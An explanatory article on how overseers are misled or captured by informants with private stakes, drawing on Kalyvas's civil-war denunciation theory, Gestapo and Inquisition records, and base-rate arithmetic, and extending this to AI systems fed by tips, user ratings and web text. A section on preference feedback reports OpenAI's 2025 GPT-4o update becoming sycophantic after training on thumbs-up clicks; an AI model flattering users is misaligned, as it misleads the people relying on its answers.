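# When an overseer's information comes from parties with stakes in its decisions

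## What goes wrong when an overseer depends on interested informants?

An overseer is a person, an organisation or an AI system that watches others and acts on what it learns about them. Most overseers see little of this directly. Police officers hear of many crimes from victims and neighbours, an army in a foreign country relies on residents to tell it who the enemy is, and a company that trains a chatbot asks its users which answers they liked. An interested informant is someone who supplies such information and gains or loses from what the overseer does with it. The stake may be money, safety or revenge, or just the pleasure of hearing agreement. It gives the informant a reason to pass on some facts and hold back others, and occasionally to make things up. The overseer will have trouble noticing this, because it relies on informants for things it can't see itself.

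Informants can draw an overseer into their private disputes, as US soldiers in Baghdad found in 2003. In *War after the War*, the reporter Packer (2003) describes going out one night with Captain John Prior and a few dozen soldiers to find a suspected member of the fedayeen, a militia loyal to the fallen government. The tip came from a local man who had already pointed the soldiers to three men in the neighbourhood, including his own brother-in-law. The soldiers broke into the suspect's bedroom and found nobody. They then drove to the house of the informant's sister, where he was supposed to arrive in a garbage truck full of weapons as part of a sting, but he never came. His sister had not seen him for a month, and she told the translator that she would kill him for turning in her husband. Prior realised that he had walked into a family feud. The soldiers told her that her husband would go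 free, and Prior's first sergeant advised against using anything more from that informant.

Prior could not check an informant's accusation against a brother-in-law as directly as he had checked one at a petrol station shortly before the raid. There, a neighbourhood councillor accused an Oil Ministry employee of stealing petrol. The man had come to collect diesel samples for testing and had five metal cans in the back of his truck. Prior opened three of them and found diesel each time.

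### Motive, truth and capture

The informant gave Prior a denunciation, which is information about a specific person given to an authority or armed group that may punish that person. A denunciation is malicious, whether true or false, if its author acts mainly for private reasons.

That last point is easy to miss because people tend to confuse an informant's motive with the truth of the report. The feud Prior learned about suggests a reason for the informant to name his brother-in-law, but it does not show that the brother-in-law was innocent, just as the empty bedroom did not clear the man the soldiers had come to arrest. The sergeant told Packer that about one tip in a hundred from Iraqi sources had worked out. That figure is a soldier's impression, and it does not show why the other tips failed. A tip can fail because the informant lied, because he was mistaken, or because the suspect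 left in time.

Spiteful informants sometimes tell the truth. In 1942 the German occupiers of Norway burned the village of Telavåg and deported its men after learning, correctly, that agents working for Britain passed through it. By one historical account, the information came from a woman angry that she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought in. Informants with no private motive can be wrong, as when a loyal villager reports a neighbour's night-time visitors as rebels and they turn out to be smugglers.

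An informant's motive still affects how far an overseer should trust a report. A man with a grudge has a reason to accuse his enemy whether or not the enemy has done anything, so his accusation should count for less than the same accusation from someone outside the quarrel. But relatives and rivals often know things that outsiders do not. An overseer that threw out every report from a person with a stake would also have to ignore crime victims, who usually want the culprit caught.

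Checking every report for truth would not fully protect the overseer either. Suppose two feuding families in a village both keep illegal rifles, but only one has a friend at the army post. The friend reports the other family's rifles, and the soldiers find them and arrest the owners. Every report was true, but the army still helped one family in its feud because the informant chose where the soldiers looked.

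An overseer is captured when its power serves its informants' ends instead of its own. *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (Kalyvas, 2003) collects cases of this from civil wars across several centuries. In one, the historian Alfred McCoy investigated the assassinations of eight prominent men in Iloilo, in the Philippines, in 1942, during the Japanese occupation. He traced all eight killings to pre-war election contests between local factions over posts such as mayor and councillor. The factions adopted whatever labels the larger war offered, "guerrilla" or "collaborator", and kept fighting their old rivals. In Guatemala, the army told a militia leader in the hamlet of Emol Central to make an example of local "subversives", and he picked his victims from Kotoh, Emol Central's traditional rival.

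Kalyvas describes these armies and the locals as using each other, rather than the armies as dupes. The army or party at the centre gains local allies, the locals gain force they could not muster alone, and the violence reflects the aims of both. Capture is therefore a matter of degree. The Guatemalan army got the example it wanted, but how far it was captured depends on whether the people killed had anything to do with the insurgency, a question the army had left to the militia leader.

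### Why most of the accused can be innocent

A little malice can make a stream of reports unreliable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. In a village of 1,000 people, 20 secretly help the rebels, and the army wants to find them. Before any report arrives, a villager picked at random has a 2% chance of being guilty, which is called the base rate.

Suppose that informants denounce 30% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent. They are good informants by ordinary standards, since they are fifteen times as likely to name a guilty villager as an innocent one. They name 6 of the 20 guilty villagers and about 20 of the 980 innocent ones. These reports are very useful to the army, because they raise the chance that a given accused villager is guilty from 2% to 23% (6 of about 26). But more than three quarters of the accused are still innocent, because innocent villagers outnumber guilty ones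 by 49 to 1, which outweighs the informants' fifteenfold accuracy in picking out the guilty.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *a* the share of guilty people whom informants denounce and *b* the share of innocent people whom they denounce, then

share of the accused who are guilty = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Now suppose private grudges double the rate of accusation for innocent people, from 2% to 4%. The army receives about 39 innocent names along with the same 6 guilty ones, and the guilty share of the list falls to 13%. If grudges instead add two percentage points to everyone's chance of being accused, guilty or innocent, the guilty share is only slightly higher, at 14%. Because these grudges are unrelated to guilt, on average fewer than one of the 20 extra accusations is against a rebel.

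| Guilty villagers (of 1,000) | Innocent people denounced | Guilty names | Innocent names | Guilty share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 6 | about 20 | 23% |
| 20 | 4% | 6 | about 39 | 13% |
| 200 | 2% | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| 200 | 4% | 60 | 32 | 65% |

The lower half of the table assumes a village where 200 people help the rebels. The informants behave exactly as before, but most of the people they name are now guilty. An army that learned to trust informants in a rebel stronghold would make serious mistakes if it trusted informants as much in a quiet district. A given amount of malice does more harm when the thing an overseer is looking for is rarer.

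Accusations made out of grudges can even look like progress to the army, because its list grows from 26 names to 45 and nothing on it distinguishes the 6 rebels from the rest. Fourteen other rebels appear on neither list. Whether the army should act on a list that is 13% right depends on what it plans to do to the people named. It might be sensible to watch the 45 houses for a week, or to wait for corroboration from a second source with independent errors, but shooting everyone on the list would kill 39 innocent villagers along with the 6 rebels.

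In the opening version, honest mistakes alone could have put all 20 innocent people on the list. Interested informants matter because they can raise *b* at will, and can do so where the overseer pays most attention.

### How interested people inform AI systems

No published work appears to apply the research on wartime denunciation to AI systems that act on what people tell them, though some comes close. In Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026), Arash Beidollahkhani argued that digital surveillance in authoritarian states has amplified networks of human informants without replacing them. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) draws on legal theory to redesign online reporting systems. In *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues asked when an AI agent should itself report wrongdoing, and they want any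 such scheme to include verification and protection against false reports. The comparison between wartime denunciation and AI therefore has to be argued for and tested. It may well hold better for some kinds of information than for others, and interested people supply AI systems with at least three kinds: reports about other people, ratings that developers use in training, and text that a system reads while it works.

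Reports about other people are the closest match to denunciation. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run a system that handles such reports since May 2025. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025), an entry in the department's inventory of AI uses, describes a large language model that processes tips submitted online to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list, and analysts see the summary before they review the details. These outputs condense and sort the tips but don't check whether they are true. Tipsters may be public-spirited, or they may be landlords, rivals or former spouses with a personal stake in the outcome.

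Social media platforms also take reports from users about other users, and they punish on a far larger scale. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, used a European Union database to count about 500 million moderation actions a month in the second half of 2025, including more than 20 million account suspensions. User reports can have prompted only some of these actions, so the total is an upper limit. Twitter's software, for example, removed one of Grimm's posts within a couple of seconds, probably before any reader had objected.

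Ratings reach a model through preference feedback, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a language model that can already produce fluent answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, people only need to compare the model's answers, not write perfect ones. The model answers the same question twice, and a person picks the better answer. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. Under this model, the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher-scoring answer. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%, when the gap is one point. The developer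 then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the choices. Developers also use feedback from other AI systems, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

Ordinary users can supply the ratings too. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it trains its models using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. An update of April 25, 2025 used those clicks more directly, as an additional reward signal, and the updated model was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the new signal. The programmer Willison (2025) highlighted its diagnosis that the changes together had weakened the main reward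 signal. If users click thumbs-up on answers that please them, training on those clicks will move a model towards pleasing them, even if neither the users nor the developer intend it.

A rating, unlike a denunciation, accuses nobody, and there is no guilt or innocence for it to get right or wrong. A user who prefers flattery and clicks accordingly has reported that preference correctly, so the village arithmetic does not directly apply. Capture is still possible, because one group's clicks can shape the answers that everyone else receives.

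Text that a system reads while it works is the least like a report. A shopping assistant may search the web for reviews before it recommends a kettle, and a recruiter's software may summarise a CV. The seller who wrote some of the reviews and the applicant who wrote the CV both gain from a favourable result, so both are interested informants, even if the seller has never heard of the assistant. The base rate matters here much as it does in the village. If few kettles are excellent and every seller calls its kettle excellent, most of the praise the assistant finds will be undeserved. An army officer can go back to a villager and ask how he knows, but the assistant often has only the page, with no reliable way to tell who wrote it or what they stood to gain.

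## When do people denounce their neighbours to an armed group?

Kalyvas, who collected the cases from Iloilo and Guatemala, later wrote *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), which gives a general theory of when civilians inform on each other in wartime. The book is mostly about irregular wars, in which guerrillas hide among civilians and there is no clear front line. He argues that almost everywhere, some people would like to see a neighbour punished, so the number of denunciations depends mainly on how safe it is to denounce someone.

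The contrast between two villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, suggests why motives alone explain little. Kalyvas describes Manesi and Gerbesi in the book's introduction as close neighbours. Their people shared a religion and mainly Albanian descent, worked small farms of about the same size, and often married each other. In August 1944 guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, and neighbours and even relatives of the victims helped plan it. Manesi presumably had grudges too, but when the same guerrillas came there looking for victims, the villagers thwarted them.

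### Why armed groups need names

An armed group in an irregular war wants to stop civilians from giving its enemy food, money, shelter or information. It could deter them by punishing those who help, but an outsider can't tell them from everyone else. If the group punishes a whole village instead, obeying it no longer keeps anyone safe, and people will turn to the other side for protection if that side can offer any. Frequently punishing the wrong people can have the same effect. A Vietnamese village chief recalled that government officials would arrest people and torture them until they confessed. Many villagers went over to the Vietcong, the communist rebels, although they didn't like them.

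Armed groups therefore have good reason to prefer selective violence, which targets particular people for what the group believes they have done. That takes detailed local knowledge. Photographs and captured documents are hard to interpret, torture tends to produce false confessions, and paid informers are expensive and difficult to recruit in contested countryside. According to Kalyvas, the most common source is a resident who volunteers a name.

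He concludes that armed groups and civilians "jointly produce" selective violence. The group has the guns but relies on locals for names, and a killing happens only where both want something from it. A Spanish woman blamed the informant more than the gunman for a murder in the town of Zamora during the civil war: "If there had not been denouncers, there would not have been assassins."

An armed group doesn't need every name it is given to be right. Armed groups often kill innocent people, but the killings can still frighten others out of helping the enemy, as long as onlookers believe the group has some way of choosing its victims. Kalyvas thinks they will believe this if the group has agents living among them and avoids obvious blunders. It also helps that people aid the weaker side in secret, so nobody can be sure a victim was innocent. One Algerian remembered hearing of murders by the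 FLN, the independence movement, and wondering who would have thought the dead were traitors. He and others told themselves that the dead must have been traitors, since the FLN had executed them. Neighbours who reason like this will not tell an armed group about its mistakes, so it can go on killing the wrong people without finding out.

### Fear of being denounced in return

A denouncer has to go on living among the victim's relatives. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had never reported the leftists who caused his uncle's death, because partisans were roaming around the village and "you did not know what could happen to you". In Northern Ireland, a widow who knew her husband's killers saw them every day but said nothing, because her father and brothers would have had to leave the country if she had spoken.

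Most people are unwilling to kill, so the relatives of a man killed after a denunciation seldom take revenge themselves. In a civil war, they can instead report the denouncer to the rival side in the hope that it will kill for them. Kalyvas calls this counterdenunciation. The family must have a good idea of who the denouncer was and be able to reach the rival group, which must be strong enough to strike. They must also feel reasonably safe, since their own denunciation could bring retaliation.

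People in a small place can often work out who informed. When a hooded informer came to one Greek village with German soldiers to point out members of the resistance, so many people in the square recognised him that he had to take the hood off. Kalyvas notes that denunciations from personal feuds are easier to trace than secret political informing. Neighbours usually know who is feuding with whom. Fear of retaliation should therefore deter people with grudges somewhat more than people acting from loyalty, although his model leaves this difference out.

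The danger to a denouncer depends on control, meaning how far one side can keep its rival out of a place and protect those who help it. If the army controls a village tightly, a victim's family will struggle to get word to the rebels, and the rebels will struggle to act on it. During the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government lost the ability to protect its sources in the countryside, and its intelligence declined. Some sources who had informed for money decided it was no longer worth risking their lives, and people with grudges against the revolution found revenge far more dangerous.

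### The condition for denouncing

Kalyvas turns this into a small model. Two villagers, A and B, each support a different armed group. A gains *x* if A's group kills B. Once B is dead, B's family may denounce A to the other group, and *q* is the chance that A dies as a result. A's own death costs A an amount *y*, which is much larger than *x*. If *p* is the chance that A's group acts on the report and succeeds in killing B, then

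A's expected gain from denouncing B = *p*(*x* − *qy*).

So A denounces B when *x* > *qy* or, to put it another way, when *q* is smaller than *x*/*y*.

In a simulation, Kalyvas sets *x*, A's gain from denouncing B, at 33 and *y*, A's loss from a deadly counterdenunciation, at 100, so denouncing is worthwhile only if the risk of a deadly counterdenunciation, *q*, is below 33%. Suppose the army has a post in A's village and the rebels only slip in now and then, so that *q* is 0.1. A gains 33 from B's death against an expected loss of 10, for a net gain of 23. If the rebels are as strong as the army and *q* is 0.5, the expected loss is 50. A would lose 17 on balance, and so stays silent.

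The chance *p* multiplies both the gain and the risk, because B's family has nothing to avenge unless B dies. In the model, *p* therefore changes how much is at stake but not whether denouncing B is worthwhile. In real villages, even a report that the group ignores has drawbacks for the informer, such as the shame of being found out, so people are unlikely to keep reporting to a group that does nothing.

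The condition does not depend on whether B is guilty. A villager who covets his neighbour's field and one who saw his neighbour carry food to the rebels will make the same choice if they have the same *x* and *q*. Fear of counterdenunciation limits how many reports an armed group receives, but it does little to filter out the false ones.

B faces the same choice about denouncing A. If one villager's group is much stronger, that villager can denounce safely and the other does not dare. If neither group can protect its supporters, both villagers keep quiet, which Kalyvas compares to nuclear deterrence. Both would denounce each other only if each group could protect its supporters in the same village at the same time. He considers that very unlikely, since each side in a civil war is trying to drive the other out.

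To explain why people stay silent when the two sides have equal control, Kalyvas has to assume that *q* is high enough for *qy* to exceed *x*. With *q* at 0.5 and *y* at 100, that holds for any *x* below 50. If A and B hated each other so much that *x* was 60, each would expect to gain 10 by denouncing the other, and both would do so.

### Where the killings should happen

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones of control. In his study of Greek villages, he put a village in zone 1 if the army had a garrison there or within an hour's distance, moved freely by day and night, and faced no rebel activity. In zone 2 the army was just as free to move, but a secret rebel organisation met in the village and rebel fighters occasionally visited at night. In zone 3 the army had a permanent garrison but could not move freely after dark, its officials usually slept away from home, and rebels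 came regularly at night. Zones 4 and 5 mirror zones 2 and 1, with the rebels in charge.

| Zone | Who controls the village | Secret helpers of the other side | Denunciations | Predicted selective killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Army, fully | Almost none | Safe to make, but mostly false | Few |
| 2 | Army, mostly | Some | Many, to the army | Many, by the army |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Many, for each side | Few | Few |
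| 4 | Rebels, mostly | Some | Many, to the rebels | Many, by the rebels |
| 5 | Rebels, fully | Almost none | Safe to make, but mostly false | Few |

Full control brings surprisingly few killings, given that denouncing is safest there. A group in full control can watch people for itself, and everyone knows it, so hardly anyone risks helping the enemy and the base rate of guilt is close to zero. In the imaginary village of 1,000 people, cutting the number of rebel helpers from 20 to 2 would cut the guilty share of the accused from 23% to about 3%. Kalyvas expects such an army to realise that most denunciations are false and ignore them, after which people stop making them. He adds that it may still imprison people or punish ordinary criminals.

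In an evenly contested village, the army has the opposite problem. It badly wants names but gets almost none, because naming a neighbour is too dangerous. Many people help the rebels and many help the army, but they do it by paying taxes or passing on military news. Killing at random would push people towards the rebels, who are close enough to take them in. An officer who judged rebel support by counting denunciations would badly underestimate it.

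Kalyvas expects denunciations mainly in villages where one side is dominant but not unchallenged. The enemy still has some helpers there, and the people who know about them can talk at tolerable risk. He therefore expects selective killings to cluster in these villages, his zones 2 and 4, and to be much rarer in the evenly contested zone between them. This contradicts the common-sense view that violence is worst where the struggle for power is closest. He expects each side to use indiscriminate violence, such as shelling or raids, where it has least control and so hardly any informants.

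### The tests in Greece and Vietnam

Kalyvas tested the theory mainly in the Argolid. He studied about seventy villages there, according to *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, a report for the foundation that funded some of his research. He reconstructed the war in each village from interviews, court archives and written histories, then compared the level of control with the violence that followed. In the chapter *Empirics II* of his book, he says the results broadly support the theory and examines the villages where its predictions were wrong.

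Some villages stayed peaceful where the theory predicted killings. Kalyvas suggests that people who had once avoided violence under pressure felt they owed each other something, and later kept quiet even when denouncing would have benefited them. The small town of Ermioni in the Argolid is probably an example. In June 1944 the Germans arrested several men there as members of EAM, the resistance organisation that had been running the town. An assembly of eighty townspeople voted in secret on whether to hand over fifteen locals, and chose to deport more than half of them. The result surprised everyone, and a smaller committee went to nearby Kranidi for advice. People there had just learned that the Germans had shot six men whom they had handed over in the same way, and they urged Ermioni to free everyone, which it did. When the rebels returned, the townspeople asked the former prisoners to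 plead against reprisals, and they did.

Other villages had more killings than the theory predicted, which Kalyvas attributes to a desire for revenge. But he found that people mostly took revenge when they had little reason to fear retaliation.

Kalyvas also compared the Argolid, where nearly everyone belonged to the same ethnic group, with Almopia, a northern Greek region divided by ethnic hostility. Violence was considerably less widespread in Almopia, which is the opposite of what we would expect if group hatred drove the killing. He attributes this mainly to military differences, including the government's ability to move people out of the mountains and closer to well-defended towns. He acknowledges that a comparison of two regions can't settle much about ethnic war in general, but the result fits his view that strong motives are not enough.

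The Greek evidence has a weakness because the same scholar devised the theory, rated the villages and gathered the records of violence. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) uses data that other people had collected for other reasons. During the Vietnam War, the US Department of Defense used the Hamlet Evaluation System to rate hamlets and villages across South Vietnam every month or quarter by how securely the government held them.

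*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), Kalyvas's review of the field, reports that the ratings matched the theory well. The Vietcong's selective violence was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets they controlled completely. It was also rarer in hamlets that were evenly contested or on the government's side. Government and American forces bombed and shelled the hamlets under total Vietcong control most heavily. The ratings came from one side in the war and may be least reliable for places its officials could not visit, but the officials who made them were not trying to prove anything about denunciation.

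Neither test shows whether fear of counterdenunciation caused the pattern. Kalyvas found no Greek who admitted to having denounced anyone, although several admitted to taking part in violence. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) notes that Kalyvas's test and later ones, including those by Welsh (2023) and Weber (2024), concentrate on how control affects violence. The denunciations that should connect the two remain largely unobserved. An absence of violence in a contested village fits the theory, but it could also mean that the likely victims had already fled.

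### Armies that did not need neighbours

Several later studies found selective killings in places where the theory predicts that nobody would inform. Rex Douglass used an extended version of the Vietnam War hamlet data to study the government's selective violence instead of the Vietcong's. He found that it fell disproportionately on contested and partly rebel-held areas. Douglass argues that a credible threat of indiscriminate attack can pressure civilians into giving information despite the risk of retaliation. Communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence.

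Gonzalo Vargas found something similar in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas. The paramilitaries could pick out individuals even in areas that the guerrillas nearly controlled. Much of their intelligence came from guerrillas who had changed sides, not from residents. They also killed for reasons other than targeting the enemy's helpers, such as protecting a trade in stolen petrol and enforcing rules of conduct. The guerrillas killed less than expected, but they also kidnapped people and seized property, which murder counts don't include.

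Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas of the West Bank and Gaza largely controlled by Palestinian factions. They attribute this to the great imbalance of power between the two sides, which gave Israel good information about places it did not hold.

Kalyvas accepts most of these findings and treats them as refinements. He would now drop the assumptions that information comes mainly from local civilians and that groups kill only to deter people from helping the enemy. This response is fair, but it narrows the theory. Fear of counterdenunciation protects people from an armed group only if the group depends on their neighbours for information. An army that can question deserters or force people to talk can find victims even where neighbours volunteer nothing.

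### Killings far from any front line

The political scientist Laia Balcells raises a harder problem. Kalyvas expects little killing where one side has full control, but she found that the amount varied greatly in such places. Her book *Rivalry and Revenge* starts with La Cerdanya, a district of Catalonia on the French border, in the first year of the Spanish Civil War. The Republicans held the district, which saw no combat. From July 1936 to May 1937 the same anarchist militia, under the same leader, patrolled all of it. The militiamen executed more than 30 people in Puigcerdà, the main town, and 3 in Bellver de Cerdanya, the next largest place. They killed 4 people in Das, which had 200 inhabitants, and nobody in Llívia, a village of similar size.

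Balcells traces the difference to local politicians. Those in Puigcerdà told the militia where to find right-wingers and even arrested some themselves, while those in Bellver stood up to the militia. The Left had only narrowly won the February 1936 election in Puigcerdà, but it dominated Bellver. Balcells argues that local leaders plan for after the war. Removing some opponents can secure a town for years if support is evenly split, but achieves nothing if one party would win anyway. Her statistical work on Spain, which Kalyvas summarises in his review, supports this argument. The first round of killings was worse where pre-war elections had been close. Later rounds were worse where more people had died in the first, which suggests revenge.

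Her evenly split towns are places where two parties had equal support before the war, whereas Kalyvas's evenly contested villages are places where two armed groups have equal control. Puigcerdà's voters were almost evenly divided, but the town had only one armed force in it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. With no enemy force nearby, a supporter of the Republic who denounced someone in La Cerdanya had little to fear at the time, so *q* was close to zero in all four places. The places differed in *x*, the value of removing a rival, which Kalyvas's model holds constant. Local ambition could therefore decide who died. The militia also didn't need to prove that anyone was secretly helping the enemy. It wanted to get rid of right-wingers because of what they might do later, and their politics were public knowledge. So the low base rate of secret helpers, which should make an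 army in full control ignore denunciations, did not restrain the militia.

Kalyvas replies that the Spanish war was conventional, fought between two armies across a front line. He would expect a different pattern in such a war because secret information about individuals matters much less. He points out that Balcells also attributes violence to armed groups and civilians acting together. On his account, the Spanish evidence does not count against the theory for irregular wars, but conventional wars are common. Balcells cites figures showing that 53% of civil wars between 1944 and 2004 were irregular and 33% were conventional, with the conventional share rising to almost 48% after 1991. She also expects similar incentives in irregular wars wherever one side faces no military challenge.

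Her findings also matter for overseers outside wartime. A police force or a social media company usually has no armed rival to whom the accused can turn. So its informants are more like the politicians of Puigcerdà than villagers caught between two armies, and it can't rely on fear to stop them from pursuing private aims.

### Control that shifts, and people who misjudge it

Armed groups often settle control of territory between themselves, but Kalyvas's model takes control as given, as if geography and troop numbers had fixed it before any denunciations. Kikuta and colleagues cite figures in which 34% of transfers of territory in Africa between 2019 and 2023 happened without violence. They also point to the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, where a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night. Each side kept to certain rules because the other could retaliate.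 If such a village is quiet, the truce between the armed groups may be as much the reason as any fear among the residents.

To see what bargaining does to the theory, Kikuta and colleagues first reduce Kalyvas's argument to a choice between two players, an armed group and a villager who might help its enemy. The group's control is a number *α* between 0 and 1. It is also the chance that the group identifies a helper correctly. A helper who gets away costs the group *s*, and killing the wrong person costs it a further *c*. The villager gains *r* by helping the enemy safely, and loses 1 if the group kills him. The group finds killing a suspect worthwhile only when

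*α* > *c*/(*s* + *c*),

and the villager finds helping worthwhile only when

*α* ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*).

Killings happen when both conditions hold. With the invented values *s* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 2/3, the group holds back when its control is at or below 25%, because it is too likely to kill the wrong person. Above 40%, helping the enemy is too dangerous, so there is nobody to kill. Selective violence occurs only between those levels, so this simpler model reproduces Kalyvas's main prediction without any denouncers.

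Kikuta and colleagues then let two armed groups bargain over *α*. A group that expects killings to work well can accept partial control and use violence to keep it. One that expects killings to work badly would rather fight for the whole territory. Places under partial control are therefore disproportionately ones where violence would have worked well anyway. A study that compares violence across levels of control will exaggerate how much control itself matters, and Kikuta and colleagues say this applies to Kalyvas's own regressions. Their argument does not show how large the error is in the Argolid or Vietnam.

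Control can also change after a villager has denounced someone. Suppose *q* is 0.1 today, but there is a 40% chance that the rebels will take over and raise it to 0.8. A villager who thinks ahead faces an average risk of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. That is above the threshold of 0.33, so he keeps quiet, although someone who looked only at the present would denounce. Kalyvas assumes that people consider only present control, arguing that they rarely think further ahead in civil wars. Former Huk rebels in the Philippines said that peasants had expected their revolt to be short. In Mozambique in 1984, RENAMO insurgents assured a village that the governing party, Frelimo, would never come back.

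Some of his other simplifications are less serious. The model has only two armed groups. Many civil wars have more, but he argues that more than two rarely compete for any one village. The model also treats each group as a single decision-maker. Clayton, Gissel and colleagues (2011), in *The Method Makes the Manuscript*, object that commanders cannot always control their fighters, particularly in rebellions that attract recruits with the promise of loot. Fighters who kill to rob their victims don't need informers to name them.

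The model also requires villagers to judge their own danger reasonably well, and Kalyvas concedes that psychologists have found people bad at this. When he asked Greeks why anyone had denounced a neighbour at even a small risk of death, several pointed to the way local people drove. With Kalyvas's values for *x* and *y*, a villager who puts the risk of retaliation at 20% expects a gain of 13 and will denounce his neighbour. If the risk is really 50%, his expected result is a loss of 17.

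## How many denunciations are private in motive, and how many are false?

Kalyvas's model works the same way whether a denouncer acts from loyalty or from a grudge, so it can't be used to estimate how common private motives are. That requires records of individual denunciations, which few armed groups leave. Kalyvas notes in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that the exceptions are the archives of large bureaucracies such as the Catholic Church and the German secret police. The best numbers therefore come from places where one authority was firmly in charge and denouncers had no rival army to fear.

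### The Gestapo files in Düsseldorf

The best-documented count concerns the Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany. In *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, the sociologist Mann (1979) drew a sample of 825 cases from the files that the Düsseldorf office kept on individuals between 1933 and 1944. Denunciations from the public started 213 cases, or 26%, more than any other source. The Gestapo's own observations and its regular agents together started 127. Mann suspects the public's real share was at least a third. Many files open with a stock phrase about what the office had "learned", without naming a source, and local Nazi party branches often passed on what neighbours had told them.

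Mann then sorted the 213 denunciations by apparent motive.

| Apparent motive | Denunciations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a private conflict | 80 | 38% |
| Loyalty to the regime | 50 | 23% |
| None recorded | 83 | 39% |

Of the 80 private denunciations, 28 came from disputes between people in the same building and 15 from family quarrels. Others involved business rivals, colleagues or money.

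In July 1935 someone telephoned the Düsseldorf Gestapo to say that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched his home the same day and found it in a sofa. They arrested the man and his wife, who both insisted they knew nothing about it. The next day a man rang to say he had planted the leaflet. He was the wife's lover, and he had written it himself and hidden it during a visit so that the Gestapo would arrest her husband. He had not expected them to arrest her too. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for knowingly making a false accusation. If the officers had arrested only the husband, the lover would have had little reason to ring back, and the file would now record an accurate tip confirmed by a search.

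Of the 130 denunciations with a recorded motive, 62% had private motives. Another 83 had no recorded motive. If all of those were private too, the share across the whole group would be 77%, and if none were, it would be 38%. So private motives outnumbered loyal ones among the cases Mann could classify, but he could not show that they were behind most denunciations.

The cases with no recorded motive may also differ from the rest. A grudge usually reached the file because the accused person complained of it or an officer uncovered it, so a case that nobody looked into closely would tend to have no motive recorded. Some of the 50 "loyal" denouncers probably had grudges too, since anyone with a grudge had good reason to write about the Führer instead. However, accused people had an interest in claiming that a grudge was behind the denunciation.

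About 30% of the Düsseldorf files are lost. If denunciations were as common in the lost files as in the surviving ones, Mann would have had about 91 more from a complete archive. In the worst case, the private share could be anywhere from 26% to 84%. But if the files disappeared more or less at random, their loss hardly affects the percentages, and the missing motives are the bigger problem.

Mann says most of the private denunciations were knowingly false, but he gives no count. The Gestapo dropped most cases that plainly had no political background. Even so, it first arrested about a quarter of the people denounced for private reasons and held them for three days on average.

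### Fear, reward and spite

People can denounce someone for private reasons without disliking them. In *Denunciation and Social Control*, the sociologist Bergemann (2017) describes two ways an authority can get people to denounce each other. In his coercion model, the authority threatens those who keep quiet or rewards those who talk, and people name whoever they think will satisfy it. In his volunteer model, the authority only listens, and people come forward to denounce their enemies. Both kinds of denouncer act in their own interest. A prisoner who invents a conspiracy to win his release is making a malicious denunciation, even if he has never met the man he names.

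The two models predict different targets. One predicts that volunteers will mostly name a single person at a time, someone of similar rank who lives nearby and whom they know well, because rivalries arise between such people. The other predicts that people under pressure will name several people and prefer those who match the authority's idea of an offender. Bergemann expects many false denunciations in both cases.

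His first test uses 468 denunciations from the Spanish diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma between 1486 and 1502. The Spanish Inquisition was looking for conversos (Christians of Jewish descent) who secretly kept Jewish practices. Until 1500, an inquisitor arriving in a village offered a grace period, usually of 30 days. Conversos who told him everything they knew during that time, including about other people, were supposed to escape trial and burning. But in Valencia, the Inquisition later tried 88% of those who had cooperated during the grace period. In 1500 the Inquisition stopped offering protection but kept inviting denunciations.

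The second test uses 411 denunciations from Muscovy, as Russia was then known, between 1613 and 1649. The tsar's subjects were supposed to report any treasonable word or deed. Free people got no reward for reporting, and officials might jail or torture them during the investigation. Prisoners believed, usually wrongly, that a report could get them released. Bergemann grouped these prisoners with people who called out that they knew of treason while officials were arresting or beating them, which stopped the beating.

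| | Soria, with grace period | Soria, without it | Muscovy, prisoners | Muscovy, free people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denounced someone from the same village (Soria) or region (Muscovy) | 48% | 63% | 81% | 88% |
| Denounced someone they knew well | 27% | 51% | unknown | unknown |
| Denounced more than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Denounced someone already dead | 25% | 5% | unknown | unknown |
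| Officials judged the denunciation false | unknown | unknown | 74% | 28% |

Most of the differences fit his predictions. Naming a dead neighbour let a frightened converso appear cooperative with little harm to anyone living, but it didn't help someone who wanted to get rid of a rival. In Muscovy, 32% of prisoners claimed to know of treason without naming a culprit, compared with 7% of free people. Among denouncers who admitted lying and explained why, 18% of the free people gave spite as the reason, compared with only 2% of the prisoners, most of whom had wanted something from the authorities.

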